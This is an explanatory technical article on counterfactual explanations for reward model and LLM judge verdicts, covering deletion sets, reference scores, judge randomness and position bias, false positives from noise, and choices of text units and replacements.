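# Counterfactual explanations of reward model and LLM judge scores

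## Reward models, LLM judges and counterfactual explanations

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that grade text. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to be higher the more people would like the response. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, prompted to rate a text or pick the better of two. Developers use both to train and compare other language models, grading far more text than people could read. Neither grader shows which parts of a text decided the result. A counterfactual explanation is one way to find out. Someone changes the text, has it graded again, and checks whether the result changes. If a winning answer loses after four of its words are removed, those words may be why it won.

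### What a reward model computes

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this construction for models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A reward model of this kind generates no text. It computes the score in one pass through the network, and the same text gets the same score each time.

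Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human annotator preferred. To turn scores into a prediction about such a pair, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength $p$, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, lets the score $r$ be any number at all. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probability becomes

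$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When $y_1$ is the preferred response, the difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 about 0.73, and a margin of 3 about 0.95. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the responses that annotators chose.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 2.3 means very little on its own. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues identify this as a particular difficulty in explaining reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024). They explain comparisons instead of individual scores. A comparison of two responses has two possible outcomes, so the task is like any other two-way classification.

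The scores have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to one prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists both of these uses, along with the evaluation of finished models. Developers also filter training data by dropping texts that score low. In each case, a quirk of the reward model affects the result. If it gives extra points for length, the texts that are kept will be long.

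### How an LLM judge differs

An LLM judge needs no new output layer and often no extra training. The user prompts it with instructions, the question and the text to grade, and the model's reply contains the verdict. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as accuracy and clarity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three common formats: a rating of one response, for instance from 1 to 10; a choice between responses A and B; and a rating against a reference answer, which helps when the model may lack the relevant facts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise format as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one of them. A rubric can also divide the verdict by criterion. For each criterion, one prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has the judge pass or fail each response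 and then name the better one.

Many LLM judges are prompted to write a rationale before giving a verdict. The plain pairwise prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* instructs the judge to compare the responses and reason thoroughly, and a program then takes the last bracketed A or B in the output as the verdict. A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so the verdict depends on the rationale as well as on the graded text. Deleting a word from the graded text may therefore change the verdict by changing the rationale. The rationale is also generated text, and nothing in the set-up ensures that it mentions what influenced the verdict, even though it reads like an explanation.

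Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained some judges to output a whole-number score from 0 to 9 directly and others to generate reasoning first. They use "LLM-judge" for reward models too, so the terms are not consistent across the literature. For the reward in reinforcement learning, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that assigns 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8 yields a reward of 7.4. They also sampled the judges' outputs with some randomness, so the same text could in principle receive a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, whereas scores from reward models of the usual design don't vary this way.

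### Counterfactual explanations

The idea is much older than language models. Hume described a cause as an object without which its effect would never have existed, and David Lewis developed the idea in the twentieth century, as Chou, Moreira and colleagues recount in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Martens and Provost first applied it to text classifiers in a working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011), and then in an article, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014). They wanted to help advertisers keep their ads off objectionable web pages. Removing six words from one page changed its class from adult to non-adult. One of the six was "welcome", as adult sites often open with a greeting and an age check. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell came to the idea from data-protection law in *Counterfactual Explanations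 without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Someone refused a loan because their income was £30,000 could learn that £45,000 would have been enough, without anyone disclosing how the system works. The idea was first applied to reward models in 2024, when Jiang and colleagues had an LLM rewrite responses to change attributes such as helpfulness, and Reber and colleagues used similar rewrites to measure average effects. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has since stopped using a fixed list of such attributes.

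Formally, let $f$ be a scorer, $x$ a text and $V(x)$ the verdict that follows from $f$, such as "A is better than B". A counterfactual explanation of $V(x)$ is a text $x'$, close to $x$, for which $V(x') \neq V(x)$. Wachter and colleagues look for it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the score that the new input should reach and $d$ measures how far it lies from the old one. The first term penalises missing the target, with a weight $\lambda$ that grows until the search comes close enough, and the second keeps the change small. This suits incomes and exam marks, which vary smoothly. Words do not, and for text the simplest distance is the number of units deleted, a unit being whatever piece of text goes or stays whole.

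Martens and Provost define an explanation in exactly these terms, and Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, extend the definition from words to any kind of input. Write $x \setminus E$ for the text without the units in $E$. Then $E$ explains the verdict if

$$V(x \setminus E) \neq V(x) \quad\text{and}\quad V(x \setminus E') = V(x)\ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

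A set of words that meets the left-hand condition is a deletion set. If it also meets the right-hand condition, it is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the left-hand condition.

Irreducibility is a weaker condition than minimum size, which requires that no other deletion set that reverses the preference has fewer units. Suppose a response scores 1.0 points higher than its rival. Deleting "tested" lowers its score by 1.2 points, deleting "clearly" or "sources" lowers it by 0.6 points each, and these losses add up. Deleting both "clearly" and "sources" reverses the preference and deleting only one of them does not, so the pair is irreducible, but it is not minimum-size because deleting "tested" alone is enough.

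- {tested} reverses the verdict. It is irreducible and minimum-size.
- {clearly, sources} reverses it as well, and neither word does so alone. It is irreducible but not minimum-size.

Every minimum-size set is irreducible, because any smaller part that worked would itself be a smaller deletion set. But an irreducible set need not be minimum-size, as the example shows. The literature uses "minimal" for both. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out the ambiguity and use the word in its original sense, irreducible. Martens and Provost treat finding a minimum-size set as one of several possible search goals. One verdict can have many irreducible explanations with no word in common, so anyone who reports one of them as *the* reason has chosen it over the others.

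Edits that don't change the verdict are also informative. A semifactual is an edited text with the same verdict as the original. For example, *even if* the response had lacked "sources", it would still have won, by 0.4 points instead of 1.0. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, $y_+$ is the winning response and $y_-$ the losing one. An edited winner $y'_+$ is a counterfactual if $r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-)$ and a semifactual if $r(x,y'_+) \geq r(x,y_-)$, so a tie counts as a semifactual.

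All of this assumes that a text always gets the same verdict. Goethals and colleagues observe that when the output varies from run to run, rerunning the system might by itself produce the change that the explanation is meant to account for. They propose running each input many times, reducing the results to one number, such as an average or a proportion, and finding which removal from the input moves that number across a threshold. They had GPT-2, an early language model, respond 100 times to a prompt for "a horrible short story about a dog", and a classifier rated the sentiment of each story. The average was negative. It rose above zero when they removed the word "horrible", although many of the stories were still gloomy. The deletion would not have counted as an explanation under a different criterion, such as having hardly any very negative stories. The same method can be applied to an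 LLM judge with random sampling, using a verdict such as "A wins in most runs".

### Attribution and average effects

Two other things that people want to know about a score are easy to mistake for a counterfactual explanation. Attribution divides the score among the parts of the input: this word added 0.8, that one took away 0.3. It is natural to assume that the words with the largest shares are the ones whose removal would reverse the verdict. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show with a toy system that they need not be. The system has three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and its decision is positive if the score reaches 1. The score is

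$$\hat{Y} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The score is 22 when all three features are present. Shapley values, the usual attribution method, are computed by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. This gives 6 to $A_1$, 6 to $A_2$ and 10 to $A_3$. Yet removing $A_3$ leaves a score of 2, and the decision stays the same. The only irreducible set whose removal changes the decision is $\{A_1, A_2\}$, the two features with the lower Shapley values.

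Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score correctly gives $A_3$ a weight of zero and $A_1$ and $A_2$ weights of 0.5 each. But a second system, with the score $A_1A_2$, has the same weights, even though removing either feature changes its decision, while changing the earlier system's decision requires removing both. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault attribution methods for this, whose designers never meant them to explain decisions.

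The other neighbouring question is about averages: how much does an attribute, such as a positive tone, matter to this reward model over many texts? Reber and colleagues define the answer as an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, $R$ is the reward model, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of a response that differ only in having or lacking the attribute. Researchers also call these versions counterfactuals, which causes confusion, and Reber and colleagues explicitly distinguish their aim from counterfactual explanation. An investigator estimating an average effect chooses the attribute beforehand and measures how the score changes, whereas one seeking a counterfactual explanation starts from a change of verdict and searches for an edit that produces it. The two approaches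 can give completely different answers. For example, an attribute that raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point has an average effect of zero, but it may still have decided every comparison.

### Validity and faithfulness

A counterfactual explanation is valid if the verdict changes when the model scores the edited text. Anyone who can run the scorer can check this. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation describes what the model responds to, rather than what sounds plausible to a reader, and it can't be established by a single run.

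The gap between a valid counterfactual and a useful explanation is clearest in image recognition. Wachter and colleagues note that methods for computing counterfactuals on large image classifiers were already in use under the name adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture that a person can barely see but that give it an entirely different label. Such a change is close to the original and reverses the verdict, so it is valid, but it explains almost nothing. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. They conclude that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original. Deleting words from a text carries the same risk. Removing a word from the middle of a sentence may leave it ungrammatical, and the verdict may then change because of a grammatical error that the original text did not have.

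Even an edit meant to change one thing changes several. Suppose a judge no longer prefers a response after the sentence that cites a source is deleted. The deletion also makes the response shorter, so the original could equally well have won because it cited a source or because it was longer. Most readers will believe the citation explanation.

A valid counterfactual explanation can also omit an attribute that influenced the prediction, so an attribute's absence is not evidence that it played no part. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. The change included race for the two black students but only the exam score for the three white students, although the same network,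 which used race, made all five predictions.

Researchers disagree about how far these explanations support causal claims. Chou and colleagues conclude from their survey that the main algorithms produce spurious correlations rather than causes and effects. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply in effect that causes are easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature, because one can change the input and watch the output. For a scorer one can run, their argument seems the stronger one, since a reversed verdict is the result of an experiment on the system itself. But that experiment tests only one deletion in one text. A general claim such as "this judge rewards citations" also requires interpreting what the deletion removed and testing other texts.

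## Deciding which change of score or verdict to explain

Before deleting any words, an investigator has to decide what change the deletion should cause. It could reverse a preference, so that response A used to beat response B and now loses. It could lower a score below a cut-off, which suits a developer who filters training data by keeping every text above that cut-off. Or it could lower the score by a set amount, such as one point, which suits reinforcement learning, where training uses the score itself and there may be no rival response or cut-off.

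### Why a lone score needs a reference point

A reward model trained on preferences has no pass mark of its own. The constant that can be added to all its scores without changing a prediction can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out. Let $C(x)$ be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Both responses to a prompt gain it, so it cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

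Preference data that only compares responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish a reward model from one that adds a different constant to the scores for each prompt. A cooking answer that scores 2 may therefore be worse, by the annotators' standards, than a tax answer that scores 0.5. So asking why a response scored 2 only makes sense relative to some other score.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about any model that predicts a quantity. Explanations of a classifier can start from the boundary between its classes, but a model that estimates age from a photograph has no such boundary. The question therefore has to include a reference value, such as why the estimate is 60 rather than 50, or why it is 60 rather than 0.

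The choice of which change to explain can completely change the explanation. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh, and response A, which scores 2.0, is "Good question! Stand it in a glass of water at room temperature." Deleting "Good question!" lowers the score by 0.4, deleting "in a glass of water" lowers it by 0.7, and deleting "at room temperature" lowers it by 0.6. Deleting more than one of these phrases lowers the score by the sum of their individual drops.

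| Outcome to explain | Loss needed | Irreducible deletion sets |
|---|---|---|
| A loses to B, which scores 1.7 | more than 0.3 | any one of the three phrases |
| A drops below a pass mark of 1.5 | more than 0.5 | "in a glass of water" alone, or "at room temperature" alone |
| A falls by at least one point | at least 1.0 | any two of the three phrases |
| A loses to C, which scores 0.8 | more than 1.2 | "in a glass of water" and "at room temperature" together |

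The wins over B and C share no explanation. Deleting "Good question!" is enough to reverse the win over B, but the phrase appears in no explanation of the win over C. Deleting both pieces of advice would also reverse the win over B, but deleting either one is enough, so the pair is not irreducible. When a rival's score is close, deleting almost any phrase reverses the win, so each explanation tells the reader little.

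The sensible response to compare against depends on what the score is for. In best-of-n sampling, it is the runner-up, because the program would otherwise have kept it. Some benchmarks compare every model's answers with those of one fixed model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses two of these, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, where the fixed model is an early version of GPT-4. An explanation of a win over that version may not apply to a comparison with a stronger model.

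Pass marks can have a meaning if the training data supplies one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the responses to a prompt, and treat rejection as one more option to choose. Their reward is

$$R(x,y)=\log\frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

so a positive value means that annotators would choose this response more often than they would reject everything. The standard varies with the prompt, since people tolerate more from a creative answer than from a factual one. A deletion that takes $R$ below zero explains why a response was acceptable, and that is a different matter from why it won. In Rho and Lee's experiments with ordinary best-of-n sampling, the number of winners that were still unacceptable more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. *Helping or Herding?* fixes the level more cheaply, by penalising training pairs whose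 two scores do not sum to zero. But zero then marks roughly the midpoint of a pair, and both responses in the pair may be bad.

Explaining a fall of a stated size in A's score requires no rival or pass mark. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats a given rival are $e^{r(A)-r(\text{rival})}$, so a fall of $\delta$ points divides the odds against every rival by $e^{\delta}$. A one-point fall turns odds of 3 to 1 into about 1.1 to 1. The size of a fall is informative only if the scale has a fixed meaning. Some reward models also predict a standard deviation for each score, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying all the scores and standard deviations of such a model by the same number changes no preference. A one-point fall in that model therefore has no definite meaning unless extra labels fix the scale. The paper uses labels tied to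 two fixed levels of quality.

### Which text to edit

To explain a verdict, one can edit the losing response as well as the winning one. Jiang and colleagues edit the winner, but they also improve the loser and compare it with the original winner. Editing the loser shows why it lost. If response B loses to response A but wins once its opening apology is removed, it lost because of the apology.

Editing the user's prompt can show which part of the request mattered. The reward model must then score both responses again, and the only safe outcome to explain is a reversed preference between them, because the offset $C(x)$ may change with the prompt. The offset cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when one response's score is compared with a pass mark.

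With an LLM judge, an investigator can also edit the rubric or other instructions, for example to test whether a hidden cue about who wrote a response decided the verdict. Such edits need a control, because rewording alone can change verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI judges ten questions in two templates with the same meaning and ran each combination 20 times. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Some of those changes may be chance, because 20 runs are too few to reliably determine the majority verdict on a close question. Still, an investigator who deletes a criterion and sees the verdict change should check that paraphrasing the criterion doesn't also change it.

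A reward model scores each response separately, so editing response A doesn't change response B's score. A pairwise judge takes both as input, so an edit to A can also affect how it assesses B. Suppose A gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra, not Sydney" and B gives it as Sydney. Deleting "not Sydney" leaves A correct but may make the judge less likely to detect B's mistake. If the verdict changes for that reason, it would be misleading to attribute the change to a loss of quality in A.

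Some evidence suggests that judges treat responses differently when they see them side by side. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' separate scores with their pairwise choices and found widespread disagreement. Yagubyan's judges gave paired responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet still picked winners. Neither result isolates the influence of the rival response, because the instructions and the form of the judge's answer also changed. Scoring the responses separately would keep the rival's rating out of the explanation, but would explain a different verdict from the one the pairwise judge gave.

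### Verdicts that vary between runs

LLM judges can give different verdicts when they judge the same responses again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on identical input. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan ran 29 comparisons 50 times with each of two judges, and on average 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict. For half of the questions, the figure was at most 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but for 28% of questions it exceeded 20%. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses and shuffled their order between runs, so part of the variation probably comes from the order.

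The usual remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Ayyagari did this with four judges on Google's cloud platform and ran every comparison ten times in a fixed order. Two runs of the same comparison still disagreed in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, and in 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences that depend on how the provider batches requests, but did not test this.

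With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, all ten runs gave the same verdict in 87.5% of the 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed, and half of these comparisons split 7 to 3 or closer. Verdicts on edited texts are probably less steady than verdicts on the originals, because a search for counterfactuals moves a text towards the point where the verdict changes.

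A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models rate each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating all three times in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, but Llama's ratings agreed less with people's. Removing randomness can also slightly reduce agreement with people. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges check summaries for factual consistency, a majority vote over three sampled runs matched human labels slightly better than a single run without sampling (80.6% versus 79.2% for the best judge).

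When a judge's output varies between runs, the outcome to explain is A's win rate or mean rating over many runs. If the provider shows the probability of each possible next token, an investigator can instead compute an expected rating by weighting each rating by its probability, as Liu and colleagues did for their rewards. The investigator must then divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the rating tokens, because some probability goes to other tokens. Without token probabilities, the investigator has to estimate the expected rating by sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier recount that G-Eval, a rating method from 2023, drew 20 ratings from GPT-4 at temperature 1.

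An expected rating also shows the size of a deletion's effect. Suppose a judge gives rating 7 a probability of 0.55 and rating 6 a probability of 0.45, and a deletion changes these to 0.48 and 0.52. The expected rating falls only from 6.55 to 6.48, but the rating at temperature 0 drops from 7 to 6, which looks like a clear effect.

If the judge writes a rationale first, however, the probabilities apply only to that rationale. Another run may produce a different rationale and different probabilities, so repeated runs are still necessary. Leaving out the rationale is a poor solution, because the judges tested in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* were generally less consistent when they answered directly.

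### Order effects

Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal that a judge favours a position. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated position bias from variation between runs, using four small open models that always took the most probable token. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

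Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same contrast. Its verdicts hardly ever changed in Ayyagari's reruns. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which swapped the order of paired summaries, counted 908 comparisons in which the order affected its answer, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary in both orders. DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no such bias. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position in *BayesJudge*, although it favoured the first in Yagubyan's study. A correction worked out on one task may therefore increase the bias on another, so it is safer to run both orders for the original text and for every edited version.

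The investigator then has to combine the two results into one outcome. A common rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, is to record a tie when the verdict differs between the two orders. This creates a third verdict, so the investigator must decide beforehand whether going from a win to a tie counts as a change. Averaging A's win rate over the two orders avoids this problem and keeps more information.

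Each order should also get half of the runs. Suppose A wins every time it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, so its average win rate is 60%. If a program picks the order at random for each of 10 runs, there is a 0.166 probability that A wins fewer than five. With five runs in each order this can't happen, because A always wins the five in which it comes first.

### False explanations from noise

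That figure of 0.166 matters because a counterfactual search tests many edits. Take a judge that prefers A in 60% of runs for reasons unrelated to order, and a word whose removal has no effect at all. The investigator runs each edited text 10 times and counts fewer than 5 wins for A as a change of verdict. The harmless word passes this test with probability

$$P(X<5)=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}\approx 0.166$$

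In a response of 50 such words, about 8 will look like explanations. Each will seem well supported, because A won at most 4 of the 10 runs without that word. Testing pairs of words produces more false explanations, since 50 words form 1,225 pairs and about 200 of those would pass by chance. Goethals and colleagues used this rule in one of their case studies, though the example they show began at 8 out of 10, where chance would produce far fewer false explanations.

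More runs reduce the number of false explanations. With 100 runs per word and a cut-off of fewer than 50 wins, a harmless word passes with probability 0.017, which gives about 0.8 false explanations in 50 words. Yagubyan estimates that 11 runs are enough for a reliable majority, meaning that the majority of 11 runs matches the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time on average. Errors at that rate would still give two or three wrong verdicts in 50 edited texts, so the estimate does not carry over to this task.

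A stricter cut-off takes less compute but misses real effects. If a change counts only when A wins at most 2 times in 10, a harmless word passes 1.2% of the time. But a word whose removal lowers A's win rate to 30% passes only 38% of the time, compared with 85% under the original rule.

It is usually better to confirm the candidates on fresh runs. The investigator tests every word 10 times, then runs only those that pass another 100 times, ignoring the earlier results because they were used to select the words. Harmless words that pass average 3.6 wins in their first 10 runs, but about 6 in every 10 new runs. For the 50 harmless words, the two stages take about 1,330 runs instead of 5,000 and leave about 0.14 false explanations instead of 0.8. The word that lowers the rate to 30% still has an 85% chance of passing the first stage, and almost always passes the second.

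New runs can confirm a result only if the provider generates new replies. If it returns stored ones, they will simply repeat any chance result from the original run. Ayyagari did not rule out such caching in his calls, so he treats his disagreement rates as lower bounds.

Fresh runs help less when the original verdict is close to even. If A's true win rate is 52%, a word that has no effect still passes the 100-run test about 31% of the time. If removing a word lowers the true rate from 52% to 49%, the majority changes even though the word hardly matters. In such cases it makes more sense to explain a drop in the win rate of a stated size, such as 20 percentage points, measured against fresh runs of the unedited text.

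## Choosing the units of text and what replaces them

After choosing the outcome to explain, the investigator has to decide how to divide the text into units and what to replace each removed unit with. These choices determine which explanations a search can find. The sentence "Ibuprofen is probably safe for children, according to two trials" will serve as an example.

### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

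Tokens can make poor explanations because they may be only parts of words. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might divide "Ibuprofen" into "Ib", "up" and "rofen". Deleting "up" leaves "Ibrofen", and few readers would accept "up" as a reason for a score. Tokens are more useful in training. The model being trained generates tokens, so a developer who wants to spread a reward over a response needs a value for each one.

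Deleting a word leaves the spelling intact but often breaks the grammar. Without "according", the example ends "safe for children, to two trials". Deleting the whole phrase "according to two trials" keeps the sentence grammatical. But finding phrases requires a parser (a program that marks grammatical structure) or another language model, and deleting some phrases still breaks the grammar. Without "Ibuprofen", for example, the sentence has no subject. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical, but it shows only that something in that sentence mattered.

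Larger units also leave fewer candidates to test, as these rough counts for a response of 120 words show:

| Unit | Number of units | Pairs | Readability | Damage to grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 160 | 12,720 | Poor, often part of a word | Broken words and sentences |
| Word | 120 | 7,140 | Good for "safe", poor for "of" | Frequent |
| Phrase | 30 | 435 | Good | Slight if the phrase is optional |
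| Sentence | 8 | 28 | Good but imprecise | None inside sentences, some between them |

Eight sentences have only 255 combinations, so a program can test them all, but thirty phrases have more than a billion. Goethals and colleagues used words as units in two of their case studies and sentences in the third, where the average explanation contained just over two sentences.

A text can be divided into units of different sizes. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, studied what language models respond to when researchers use them as stand-ins for consumers. He mostly used single words as units, but kept a travel time such as "5 hours" whole because "5" and "hours" have one meaning together. He preferred words to tokens because researchers choose words, and because each model splits text into tokens differently.

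### What to put in the gap

The table shows how the first half of the example changes when an investigator removes "probably". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model.

| Replacement | What the scorer receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain deletion) | "Ibuprofen is safe for children" | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Underscore | "Ibuprofen is _ safe for children" | What if a word visibly stood here, but nobody could read it? |
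| Mask token | The same, with a special token that marks a hidden word | The same question, in a notation that some models learned in training |
| Null embedding | Every word, but with a stock embedding in place of the one for "probably" | What if this position carried no information? |
| Neutral paraphrase | "Ibuprofen is likely safe for children" | Does the wording matter if the meaning stays the same? |
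| Sampled text | "Ibuprofen is generally safe for children", "Ibuprofen is not safe for children", and so on | How does this word compare with what usually stands here? |

Deleting the hedging word without replacing it leaves a fluent sentence but makes the claim bolder. If the score falls, the original response may have won because it was cautious. This is a valid counterfactual explanation as long as the investigator reports the changed claim as well as the deleted word.

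Goethals and colleagues mostly replaced text with underscores, which indicate to the model that text is hidden. They got comparable results with mask tokens. They also distinguish between replacing text to explain an output and editing it later to improve the output. For example, removing "horrible" explained why the dog stories were gloomy, but a user who wants a horrible story would need to paraphrase the word.

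A mask token makes most sense for a model like BERT, an older language model trained to predict the words that such tokens replace. Most reward models and LLM judges are built on models trained to predict the next token, and many of these were never trained with mask tokens. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, left masking out of their tests on such models because it produced degenerate outputs. Work on reward models still uses it. For example, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates its method with the text "I like apples", which has a reward of 2.1, and replaces "like" with a mask.

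*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a null embedding in a process reward model, a kind that scores the steps of a piece of reasoning. It gives token $i$ the value

$$\mathcal{I}_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

where $E$ is the list of embeddings for the whole text, $R$ is the reward, and $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same list with a null embedding at position $i$. The null embedding is that of the padding token, which programs use to fill up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Training code normally hides padding from the rest of the model. A reward model may therefore never have learned to treat this token as an absence. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which measures how prompt tokens affect the probability of a fixed response, uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token instead. That token has a meaning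 of its own, namely that the text is over, which is an odd message in the middle of a sentence.

Another option is to leave the text alone and stop the model from using one token. Current language models compute each position from the others through a step called attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen token instead of deleting it, because deletion would shift the positions of later tokens and might change how the tokenizer splits the text. This method and null embeddings both require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with a judge that runs on a provider's servers.

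Sampling asks a language model to fill the gap from the surrounding text. Let $w$ be a candidate filler, $p(w \mid \text{rest})$ its probability given the remaining words, and $x_{u \leftarrow w}$ the text with unit $u$ replaced by $w$. The average score is

$$\bar r = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{rest})\; r(x_{u \leftarrow w})$$

Suppose the original text scores 1.1, and the sampler replaces "probably" with "generally" (probability 0.5, score 1.2), "usually" (probability 0.3, score 1.0) or "not" (probability 0.2, score −2.0). The average score is 0.5, so "probably" appears to be worth 0.6 points. But the whole drop comes from "not", which reverses the advice. With only the other two fillers, the average would be 1.125, slightly above the original. An investigator should look at the individual samples as well as the average. If a word is easy to guess, the sampler will keep putting it back, so its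 measured effect will be small even if the score depends on it heavily.

### Missing content or damaged text?

All these methods rest on one assumption. If $\rho$ is the replacement, the investigator computes

$$\Delta_\rho(u) = r(x) - r(x_{u \leftarrow \rho})$$

and interprets it as the effect of the missing content. This is correct only if the score of the edited text reflects what is missing and not the damage done in removing it.

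An edit can leave a grammatical error, which may lower the score whatever word is missing. It can also produce out-of-distribution text, which is unlike anything in the training data, so training did not determine how the model should score it. The resulting score can be too low, too high or unchanged, and running the scorer once does not separate the effects of errors and unfamiliar text from the effect of the content.

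### Input reduction

The assumption can fail without any visible change in the output. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a common measure of a word's importance, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the word is removed. They repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the model kept its answer, a procedure they called input reduction. If the measure works, the remaining words should be the important ones.

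The remnants made no sense. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. It gave the same correct answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, remnants averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People who saw only the remnants did far worse than people who saw the full inputs, scoring 31.7 out of 100 on the reading task compared with 80.6. People were split almost evenly when asked to choose between a remnant and an equally short version made by random deletion.

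In one example, a question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named practice sites for two teams. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first. The question no longer showed which team it was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Each shortened question is a semifactual because the answer did not change, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the remaining words were the model's reason for that answer.

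Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the models to be uncertain about nonsense. The researchers continued training with an extra term that rewarded spread-out probabilities on the remnants, which partly fixed the problem. On the reading task, the average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on normal questions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, remnants grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

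These were small models by today's standards, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes a similar problem in LLMs. They may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it is removed, and they answer questions that lack the necessary information. Likewise, if someone removes the name of a capital city from a response, an LLM judge may fill it in from its own knowledge and keep its verdict, even though the name would have mattered to a reader.

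### Retraining after removal

A large fall in performance can be just as misleading. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on a standard set of photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of what a classifier needs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

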